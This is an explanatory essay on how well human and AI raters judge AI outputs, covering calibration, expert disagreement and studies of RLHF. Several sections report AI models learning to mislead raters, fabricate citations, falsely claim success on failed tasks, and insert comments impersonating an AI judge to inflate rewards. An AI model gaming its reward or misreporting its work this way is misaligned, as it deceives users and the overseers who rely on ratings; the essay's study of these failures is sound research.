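overconfidence = average confidence − share right = 90% − 70% = 20 percentage points

A gap this large is very unlikely to be bad luck over 100 verdicts, but it easily could be over ten. A rater with a 90% chance of being right each time would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time.

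The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, shows how much harm overconfidence can do. For each verdict, subtract the stated confidence from 1 if the verdict was right or from 0 if it was wrong, then square the result. The average of these squares is the score, and lower is better. The overconfident rater scores

0.70 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.30 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

Someone who tosses a coin for every verdict and always reports 50% confidence also scores 0.25, so by this measure the rater's overconfidence cancels out the whole benefit of being right 70% of the time.

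A calibrated novice can therefore be more useful than an overconfident expert. Suppose the overconfident rater is an expert, and a novice judges the same 100 outputs. The novice feels 90% sure about 30 of them and admits to guessing on the other 70. The developer can afford to have 70 of the outputs judged again by a specialist who is right 95% of the time.

| | Overconfident expert | Calibrated novice |
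|---|---|---|
| Verdicts at 90% confidence | 100, of which 70 are right | 30, of which 27 are right |
| Verdicts at 50% confidence | None | 70, of which 35 are right |
| Wrong verdicts without the specialist | 30 | 38 |
| Wrong verdicts after the specialist replaces 70 | 12.5 on average | 6.5 on average |

The developer should choose the expert, who makes fewer mistakes, unless a specialist can check 70 of the outputs, in which case the novice is the better choice. The expert is equally sure of every judgment, so the developer can only pick the 70 at random, which leaves about nine of the expert's mistakes in the remaining 30. The novice has already identified the outputs that need checking, and only three mistakes remain among the rest. The outputs that puzzle a novice may be harder for the specialist too, but the novice would still be the better choice as long as the specialist was right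 on at least 87% of them.

The novice's real advantage is that their more confident verdicts are more often correct. A developer who knows that an expert is right 70% of the time when they say 90% can correct the number, but this doesn't show which verdicts to check. Another expert might be right 85% of the time when they say 99%, and 55% of the time when they say 90%. That expert is just as overconfident overall, but the developer could correct both numbers and send the less certain verdicts to the specialist.

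### Why confidence is a poor guide

People cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on how good it is, so flimsy but repetitive evidence can make people very sure. A polished AI answer may have the same effect because its summary, explanation and worked example support one another. But the same model wrote all three, so they may share a mistake.

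Some professionals, such as weather forecasters and engineers, seem to know the limits of their expertise and usually refuse to judge matters outside it. Kahneman and Klein associate this with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. A rater who never hears about a mistake lacks these reasons for caution.

Few studies seem to have directly measured calibration among raters of AI outputs. The four freelancers who could barely distinguish AI articles from human ones still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. That scale doesn't correspond to percentages, so it can't show exactly how overconfident they were, but people who were close to guessing should have chosen a much lower number.

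### Skill that stops at the edge of a task

Confidence that is well founded on one task may not be on a related one. Auditors can be skilled with hard data, such as the money customers owe, but much less skilled at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and consider it normal. It is dangerous because neither the professionals nor the people who consult them can easily tell where the skill ends.

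A recent experiment with fake X-rays, published in the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) journal *Radiology*, shows such a boundary. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the 17 radiologists who took part came from six countries and had between zero and 40 years' experience. Half of the 264 X-rays were real and half were AI-made. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of images that ChatGPT had generated, without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that some images were AI-made.

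Once the researchers had warned them, the radiologists distinguished real X-rays from fake ones with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The earlier 41% figure isn't comparable because it is a share of radiologists, not of verdicts. If the radiologists were equally accurate with real and fake images, 75% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35. Individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%.

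The unprompted result is closer to hospital conditions, where nobody warns radiologists that an X-ray may be fake. Being suspicious of every X-ray would not be practical. If one in 1,000 were fake and radiologists judged them all as they did after the warning, they would have a 75% chance of catching the fake but would wrongly flag about 250 genuine X-rays.

Years of experience made no measurable difference. Kahneman and Klein's conditions would predict this, because decades of reading genuine X-rays provide no feedback about fake ones. But with only 17 people, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, since a correlation had to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant.

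The kind of experience did matter. Radiologists who specialised in bones and joints were significantly more accurate than the others. The fakes tended to have overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and unusually clean fractures, which these specialists are well placed to notice. The researchers have since published a set of fakes with quizzes, which could give radiologists the feedback they don't get in their daily work.

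The experiment tested only whether radiologists could recognise that an X-ray didn't show a real wrist, so the results don't count against their ability to diagnose a broken one. A developer who hires radiologists to rate AI-written reports is relying on a third ability, noticing when a report doesn't fit its image, and should test them on that directly.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

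Researchers judge proposals as part of their job, but they find out late, if at all, whether their judgments were right. Someone has to spend weeks or months carrying out an idea before anyone knows whether it works, and most rejected ideas are never carried out.

In an earlier experiment, experts on language models had rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers, and also expected them to work better. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then paid 43 researchers to carry out 43 of those ideas, 24 by AI and 19 by people. Each participant chose preferred topics and received an idea at random from those topics, without knowing who or what had written it. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas had come from.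 Scores ran from 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas, before → after | Change | AI ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The overall score fell by 1.35 points more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The AI ideas led by 0.79 points beforehand and trailed by 0.56 afterwards. When each idea is counted once, the lead is statistically significant but the deficit is not. The deficit becomes significant if every review is counted separately, but four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence. So the experiment shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, without establishing that the human ideas were better.

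On most measures, scores given before the experiments were only weakly related to scores given afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting than the others once the results were in. Knowing the field was not enough for the first group of experts to tell which proposals would succeed. The study shows what they would have learned from prompt feedback and how much work it would have taken to provide it. It does not prove that delayed feedback caused their errors, since nobody compared them with experts who had received prompt feedback.

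### Whether execution is a fair test

The final scores are still opinions. The second group of reviewers could see the results and the code, which makes their opinions better informed, but they might also have undervalued a good idea with a disappointing first result. Reviewers may also be harsher on finished papers. Human ideas lost 0.63 points on the overall score while their other scores barely changed, so a similar part of the AI ideas' 1.98-point fall may have nothing to do with their quality. The remaining 1.35 points are better evidence about quality than the full fall.

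The rules also let participants change details such as the dataset but not the main method. Real researchers drop or repair a method that isn't working, and a proposal that fails as written may still lead to useful work. The restriction could have hurt the AI ideas more if they needed more repair. But needing repair is a weakness in an idea, and the original reviewers had given the AI ideas high scores as written.

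Unequal effort is another possible explanation. Participants spent an average of 94 hours on AI ideas and 113 on human ones. However, reviewers found the two groups of projects equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score. The effect of dropouts is harder to assess. Of the 66 people who started, only 43 finished. Si and colleagues attribute one withdrawal to an overly vague idea and the rest to personal reasons, but people with discouraging projects may be more likely to quit and give a personal reason.

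Whether an experiment succeeds can also depend on the threshold chosen for success. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six AI models propose small follow-up experiments to recent papers, state in advance what result would count as success, and estimate the chance of getting it. Other AI agents then ran the experiments. In one case, four proposals tested the same hypothesis, and three AI reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three of the proposals had required a difference of 5 percentage points and succeeded, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. A forecaster could look badly calibrated after such a failure despite having been right about the hypothesis.

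The models' forecasts were better than always predicting the usual success rate. But the models that had searched the literature and studied the code were not measurably more accurate than fresh copies that saw only the paper and the proposals.

The AI ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so their scores don't show how current models would do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. Experts who did not know the source found the AI proposals closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected chance of success. But the published papers had already survived experiments and selection, and the models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the best current models would do against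 untested human ideas.

### How far researchers agree

If outcomes are too slow or expensive to collect, a developer may rely on experts' preferences instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined how far this works for AI safety research. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

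The researchers also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
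| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It may have made strong confidence a better sign that an outsider would agree, perhaps because people who had misread a proposal found out and became less sure. But the 68% rests on only 65 comparisons, so the rise from 59% could be chance. The table also measures agreement rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether the researchers were calibrated. At most it suggests that their weak and medium confidence meant little.

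Baig and colleagues built a test for AI models from pairs of proposals. They kept a pair only if one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident in both scores after discussion. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores implied the same preference an estimated 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen researcher's preference 60% of the time, and most other models did no better than chance.

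The 77% measures how often the researchers agreed on a favourable selection of pairs, not how often they were right. If one proposal in each pair is really better, then whenever two researchers disagree, one of them is wrong, so with disagreement on 23% of pairs their average accuracy cannot exceed 88.5%. Their unselected preferences before discussion agreed only 53% of the time, which lowers the limit to 76.5%. Accuracy could be much lower in both cases, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

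A model that always identified the better proposal would lose a point wherever the researcher had chosen the worse one. A developer can therefore use TASTE to test whether a model could stand in for these researchers, but not whether it has better judgment than they do.

Readers who commented on *TASTE* objected that the comparison favoured the researchers, who could discuss their verdicts while the models could not. One author replied that a good reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a simulated discussion, but accepted that a fairer claim might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader thought neither side had enough time. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it, while the reviewers in the experiment by Si and colleagues spent 52 minutes on each paper.

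More time would settle only some of the disagreements. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. Only an experiment could resolve those, and nobody carried out the proposals. A further 21% arose because researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, which no experimental result would settle.

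*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored research choices by their results rather than by expert preferences. It set eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model, and recruited 24 human experts. Each expert or AI model decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code so that programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each had up to 40 hours on one specialised AI chip. The main measure was how quickly a model matched the best human attempt on the same problem. A model that reached the expert's 40-hour result in 20 hours would score 2.

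Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of its lead is uncertain, but even a score of 1.15 would put it ahead of the best expert. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The contrast with TASTE is partly due to different models and standards of success, but the feedback also differed. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick results. After each experiment, the model or expert saw a new score and could change course, whereas the researchers and models in TASTE had to judge every proposal without seeing any results.

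## Outputs trained to win approval

Before training, a developer can measure how often a rater approves wrong answers, but that rate can be badly misleading afterwards because training changes the outputs the rater sees. RLHF makes whatever raters approve more common, including the wrong answers they approve by mistake. If training produces wrong answers that pass the checks raters rely on, raters will approve a larger share of wrong answers than they did before.

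### How selection raises false approvals

Suppose half of the answers a model might give to a question are right, and the raters are the expert and the novice from the earlier example. Both approve 90% of the right answers, but the expert approves 20% of the wrong ones and the novice 80%. Each rater always gives the same verdict on a particular answer. Training then raises the probability of every approved answer, relative to the rejected ones, by the same factor.

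| Boost to approved answers | Right answers, trained on the expert | Expert's false-approval rate | Right answers, trained on the novice | Novice's false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 4 times | 70% | 50% | 52% | 94% |
| 16 times | 78% | 80% | 53% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 82% | 100% | 53% | 100% |

The expert is still a much better rater to train on, but with a boost of 16, the expert's false-approval rate has risen from 20% to 80%. Most of the wrong answers the expert would have caught have disappeared, so most of the remaining ones are ones the expert misses. A developer who still relied on the rate measured before training would expect the expert to catch four in five wrong answers, but the expert now catches one in five.

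Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. When a developer maximises the reward minus β times the KL penalty, the ideal trained model gives each response a new probability proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

If approved answers have a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0, a β of 0.72 gives the boost of 4 in the table and a β of 0.36 gives the boost of 16. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the responses that show it have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than those that don't. Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. If raters tend to favour agreement, the reward model will tend to score it higher, and stronger training will usually produce more of it. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses, without further training, has a similar effect.

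The rule also implies that training of this kind can only amplify behaviour the starting model already shows. If that model almost never agrees with false beliefs, there is little to amplify. However, the formula treats each prompt separately, while in practice a habit that wins approval on one question can carry over to thousands of others.

### Readers with three minutes and programmers with ten

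Wen and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the problem in a controlled experiment with human raters. For the reading task, they used Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's ratings of such arguments, and another with the reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B to pass the two easiest tests for each problem.

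The 35 readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes to judge each answer, could see the passage, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The 10 programmers, students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. The researchers had screened out 10 of the 45 readers and 10 of the 20 programmers they originally hired, for reasons such as low accuracy, carelessness or cheating. Raters did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice.

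| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-approval rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated false approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Lack of effort doesn't explain the results, because readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

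Before training, the model's bad arguments were often easy to reject. Some began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the model stuck to one answer and supported it with invented statistics, selective quotations or subtly faulty reasoning about causes. The trained model's programs were less likely to contain the obvious crashes that raters looked for first. They were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

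### What an approval was worth afterwards

These changes make an approval much weaker evidence. Suppose half of the answers are right and readers approve 90% of the right ones, which is an assumption and not a finding. Out of 100 answers, they then approve 45 right ones. With a false-approval rate of 41.0% they also approve 20.5 wrong ones, and with a rate of 65.1% they approve about 32.6. The share of approved answers that are right therefore falls from

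45 / 65.5 = 69% to 45 / 77.6 = 58%

Meanwhile, the approval rate rises from about 66% to 78%. On the same assumptions, the share falls from 66% to 56% with the Chatbot Arena reward and from 75% to 65% for programs.

The 90% figure is probably too high. If half of the answers were right, the error rates in the first column of the table imply that readers approved only about 55% of the right answers before training and 48% after it. The share of approved answers that were right would then have fallen from about 57% to 42%. This estimate is rough because the false-approval rates come from a subset of the questions. But if it is close, a reader's approval after training was a reason to trust an answer slightly less. Adding readers would not necessarily have helped, since a majority vote among people who are each wrong 58.5% of the time tends to be wrong more often than one of them alone.

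*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses the opposite figure, the share of approved answers that are wrong, and calls it *false trust*. False trust rises from 31% to 42% in the calculation above. In the paper's own experiment, it was lowest when people saw an answer's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

### A replication that failed

Two years later, it is much less clear that ordinary RLHF would have produced such models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, and the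 reward could favour only arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena type of reward, but supplied the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the older model or its prompting may have contributed to the original result.

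The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the discussion forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software commonly shortens text, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That situation is realistic, but their paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard practice. A competent developer would try to avoid both choices.

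The critique weakens the experiment as evidence of how often RLHF produces misleading models. It weakens the evidence about raters less, because the readers did approve many more of the wrong answers, whatever had gone wrong in training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment, though they found that the software had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. They also did not test whether people could recognise the 28% of answers that were still wrong. Better accuracy doesn't show that people could, because right answers and false approvals can rise together, as in the expert's columns in the first table.

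They also accept that the underlying risk is real and say it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback. Shapira and colleagues cite one such case, in which OpenAI blamed a decline in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

### Lack of time, skill or information

Reading a 3,700-word passage in three minutes means reading more than 1,200 words a minute, so the readers could only search for relevant parts. The people who had established the right answers had no time limit. Since the questions tested reading comprehension rather than specialist knowledge, more time would probably have prevented many of the readers' mistakes. However, the people who established the right answers also hadn't been shown a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

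Programming is more likely to expose a lack of skill. The students had training and so count as experts in the sense used here, but a professional might have understood a tangled program that the students could only test. Because the same people judged both versions under the same conditions, the study can show that the trained model's outputs were harder to judge. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' ability, so we can't tell whether more time would have helped the students more than more experience.

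Other raters fail because nobody has shown them the relevant facts. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people used a shopping chatbot to look for a product with a particular feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution, without being able to see the specifications. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and half used a version trained on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A larger language model supplied the training ratings, so people took part only in the final test.

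| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning whether the product was suitable (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |
| Actual benefit (−1 = unsuitable product, 0 = no purchase, 1 = cheapest suitable product) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

One chatbot's immediate ratings did not show that it was harming shoppers, who on average would have been better off buying nothing. An expert in televisions would have had little advantage over them, because the deciding fact was in a specification that only the chatbot could see. Delaying the rating until the outcome is known helps with this kind of failure, and simulating the outcome avoids the wait. The simulation must not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, or training could reward the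 chatbot for making the predicted outcome look better.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what a chatbot says about the cheapest product. Before training on user satisfaction, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the desired feature in 11.8% of cases where its information showed otherwise, and in 20.9% of cases where it had no information. Training raised these figures to 67.9% and 84.5%. It also raised correct claims about products that did have the feature, from 87.5% to 97.8%. The test used equal numbers of all three cases, so when the model claimed the feature was present, it was right 73% of the time before training and 39% after. The model's estimated beliefs about the feature shifted less than its claims did, which suggests that training mainly changed what it reported.

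### Judges of similar ability

None of these experiments compared novices with strong experts. The closest substitute is a Google DeepMind experiment in which the judge was another AI system. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The reward came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the trained model could at the start.

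This did not protect the judge for long. The reward kept rising, but the judge's verdicts became a worse guide to whether the answers were right, and accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. The trained model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The decline was faster when the judge was asked to compare two solutions, as in most RLHF. It was slower when the same model was also trained to criticise solutions and the judge could read the criticism.

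A human mathematician would be unlikely to fall for a solution that includes a statement of its own approval, so we can learn little about experts from this trick. People can also notice something odd and change how they judge, whereas the researchers kept this judge fixed. Still, for human raters too, matching the model's ability at the start is probably not enough, because training improves the model but does not fix the rater's weaknesses.

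The same experiment provides some evidence about the effect of limiting an evaluator's time. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words, and its verdicts deteriorated sooner. The underlying model was the same, so this is more like giving an expert less time than hiring a novice. The result suggests that a developer who pays for experts but gives them only a few minutes per output may lose much of the benefit.

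Experts may be most easily fooled where checking is tedious rather than difficult. A lawyer can look up a case far more reliably than a novice can, but loses that advantage by only glancing at the references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in versions trained only to predict text to 56.7% in versions with further training. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations. It rated the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

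We would expect this pattern if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced, but Naboulsi concludes only that this explanation is possible. The models may instead have invented sources because they had learned to follow instructions and the prompt asked for sources. Contrary to the study's prediction, the increase was also no larger on the questions where the incentive to fabricate should have been strongest. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether the fabrications changed with it.

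### Training on checkable answers

If raters' mistakes cause the problem, an error-free reward should reduce it. Wen and colleagues tested this by training their models with rewards based on the correct answers to the reading questions and the full set of programming tests. People then judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness increased, and false approvals rose much less than they had with the flawed rewards. The reading arguments were mostly unconvincing, because the training had not rewarded the model for arguing well, and readers often said they were unsure. Raters of the programs became more confident and better calibrated. In the DeepMind experiment, a reward based on the correct final answers gave a peak accuracy of 77.3%, compared with 72.6% for the AI judge's reward.

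But the check has to be thorough. The misleading programs came from training with a mechanical reward whose only fault was that it ran too few tests. A model can learn to pass an incomplete set of tests in the same way that it learns to satisfy a hurried rater.

Even a complete check covers only correctness. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to report its failures in an arithmetic puzzle, then trained it 20 separate times with a reward for correct solutions only. The resulting models had similar ability, solving between 34% and 49% of the problems, but they reported between 26% and 90% of their failures. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which should make no difference apart from rounding, moved the reporting rate between 19% and 85%.

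On average, the models admitted failure almost as often as before, 63% of the time, down from 68%. So the reward left their honesty about mistakes largely to chance, whereas a flawed rater might teach them to hide mistakes. Some also presented wrong answers as successes. In 19 runs with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, these false claims made up between 2% and 59% of failures.

Feng and colleagues got models to admit failure much more consistently by penalising them for drifting from their original behaviour on problems they got wrong. The penalty lowered the smaller model's success rate but slightly raised the larger one's. It only preserves existing behaviour, so a developer must first teach the model to report failures. Raters who rely on those reports also need to know how often the model they are using makes them, because two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how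 often they report failures.

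## Whose verdict counts where no outside fact decides

A developer can test a program or check a sum, but no test shows which of two short stories is better written, or how firmly a chatbot should steer a lonely user towards a doctor. Raters often disagree about such outputs. Developers usually average their scores or count their votes, but whether that makes sense depends on why the raters disagree.

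### Why judges disagree

Suppose two raters read a chatbot's reply to a man who has just lost his job, and one approves it while the other rejects it. One may be tired and would answer differently tomorrow. One may have missed that the reply gives the wrong deadline for claiming unemployment benefit. Or both may understand the reply but disagree about whether a chatbot should comfort people or get them to act.

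| Source of disagreement | What would reveal it | What averaging does |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Raters contradict their own earlier verdicts on the same item | Cancels much of it |
| Unequal competence | Some raters do better on similar items with known answers | Dilutes the better raters' verdicts |
| Different values or purposes | The disagreement survives when raters have the same facts and expect the same effects | Produces a compromise that perhaps nobody holds |

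Repeat ratings show how much of the disagreement is noise. Suppose raters choose between pairs of replies, and a rater who sees a pair again reverses the earlier choice 20% of the time. If two such raters had the same underlying preferences and their slips were unrelated, they would also disagree with each other on 20% of pairs. Suppose they actually disagree on 35%. Let d be the share of pairs on which their underlying preferences differ. On those pairs they will disagree 80% of the time, because a slip by one of them produces an accidental agreement. So

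0.35 = 0.20 × (1 − d) + 0.80 × d

which gives d = 25%. The true figure is lower if raters remembered some of their first answers, since they would then seem steadier than they are.

Repeat ratings cannot show whether that 25% comes from differences in competence or in values. To find out, the developer needs items with known answers, such as replies with planted factual errors. If one rater catches nine of ten errors and the other catches three, skill probably explains some of their other disagreements too. If both catch nine, a difference in values becomes more likely, although someone who spots wrong deadlines may still be poor at predicting how a distressed person will react.

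The developer can also interview the raters, or give them the facts they lacked and see whether they change their minds. The second method is safer than relying on interviews alone, because people may not know their own reasons. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals and later described their criteria in a questionnaire. The researchers edited a small language model to imitate each expert's scores. Adding the expert's stated criteria to basic background information made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine and more accurate for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or that they rationalised their scores afterwards. But the editing method may have made poor use of the written criteria, so the result is only a reason to be cautious about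 interviews.

### Trained writers and general readers

The disagreement between experts and lay readers over AI prose could involve all three sources. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, 28 writers, nearly all from leading US master's programmes in creative writing, competed with language models at imitating 50 admired authors, including Virginia Woolf and Han Kang. For each imitation, writers and models received the same 20 sample passages, description of the author's style and summary of what the new passage should contain. The new passages were at most 450 words long. The writers had no time limit and earned $75 per passage.

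The researchers first prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three models from 2024. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to reproduce the passage from its summary. They left the original passage that the contestants had to imitate out of the training data.

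The same 28 writers then acted as expert judges, though never of their own work, and three of them compared each human passage with an AI one. The majority preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the 150 pairs with prompted models, but preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of the 90 pairs with the fine-tuned model. Five of the 131 lay judges also compared each pair, and their majorities chose the AI passage in 56% of cases before fine-tuning, which could easily be chance, and in 68.9% afterwards.

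A larger panel removed most of that doubt. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 516 college-educated general readers, with about 20 judging each pair. The experts were the same 28 writers, so this paper is not a second test of expert taste. Its figures count individual choices, which are less lopsided than majority votes:

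| How often judges chose the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted AI | about 27% | about 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted AI | about 29% | about 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

The paper's odds ratios can make the preferences look stronger than the percentages do. The ratio of 5.42 for general readers on quality describes the same 70% preference, because it compares odds of 70 to 30 for the AI passage with odds of 30 to 70 for the human one. The experts' preference for the fine-tuned AI on quality was modest, with a margin of error from roughly 52% to 63%, and it rests on only 30 AI passages, each of which appeared in three pairs.

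The experts did have preferences, however. Judging from the paper's agreement coefficient, two experts chose the same passage in roughly 84% of the fine-tuned pairs, compared with around 60% for two general readers. The AI clearly won some pairs with the experts and clearly lost others. General readers may have stable but varied tastes, or they may have been choosing almost at random in close cases. Without repeat ratings, their low agreement fits either explanation.

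The written reasons suggest that the two groups also wanted different things. Lay judges often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. One complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations and pointed to particular lines. Two independently faulted an imitation of the French writer Annie Ernaux for spelling out a difference in social class that the scene already made plain.

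The lay judges did not necessarily misunderstand the task. The on-screen instructions defined quality by how well ideas flow, how smooth the writing is and how well it achieves its goals, so a reader who rewarded a passage that was easy to read was following at least two of the three criteria. One of the experts later admitted to looking mainly for readability too.

### Better prose or fewer giveaways

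Training on an author's books may have made the AI's writing better. Or the prompted passages may already have been good, and the experts may have marked them down because they recognised habits they associate with AI.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. General readers showed no aversion to prompted passages that Pangram flagged more confidently, but experts were less likely to choose them. This penalty largely disappeared after fine-tuning. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of it before fine-tuning and a share indistinguishable from zero afterwards. The correlation between experts' verdicts on quality and on style also fell from 0.64 to 0.39, as we might expect if suspicion had been lowering both.

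But the vanishing penalty is weaker evidence than it looks. Pangram scored nearly all the fine-tuned passages as human, so its scores varied too little to correlate much with the experts' choices, whatever the experts were reacting to. Clichés don't settle the matter either, because a cliché may reveal that a machine wrote the passage, but it is also a fault in human writing, and removing it improves the prose. The two explanations conflict only over habits that reveal an AI without making the writing worse, such as often naming characters Emily or Sarah.

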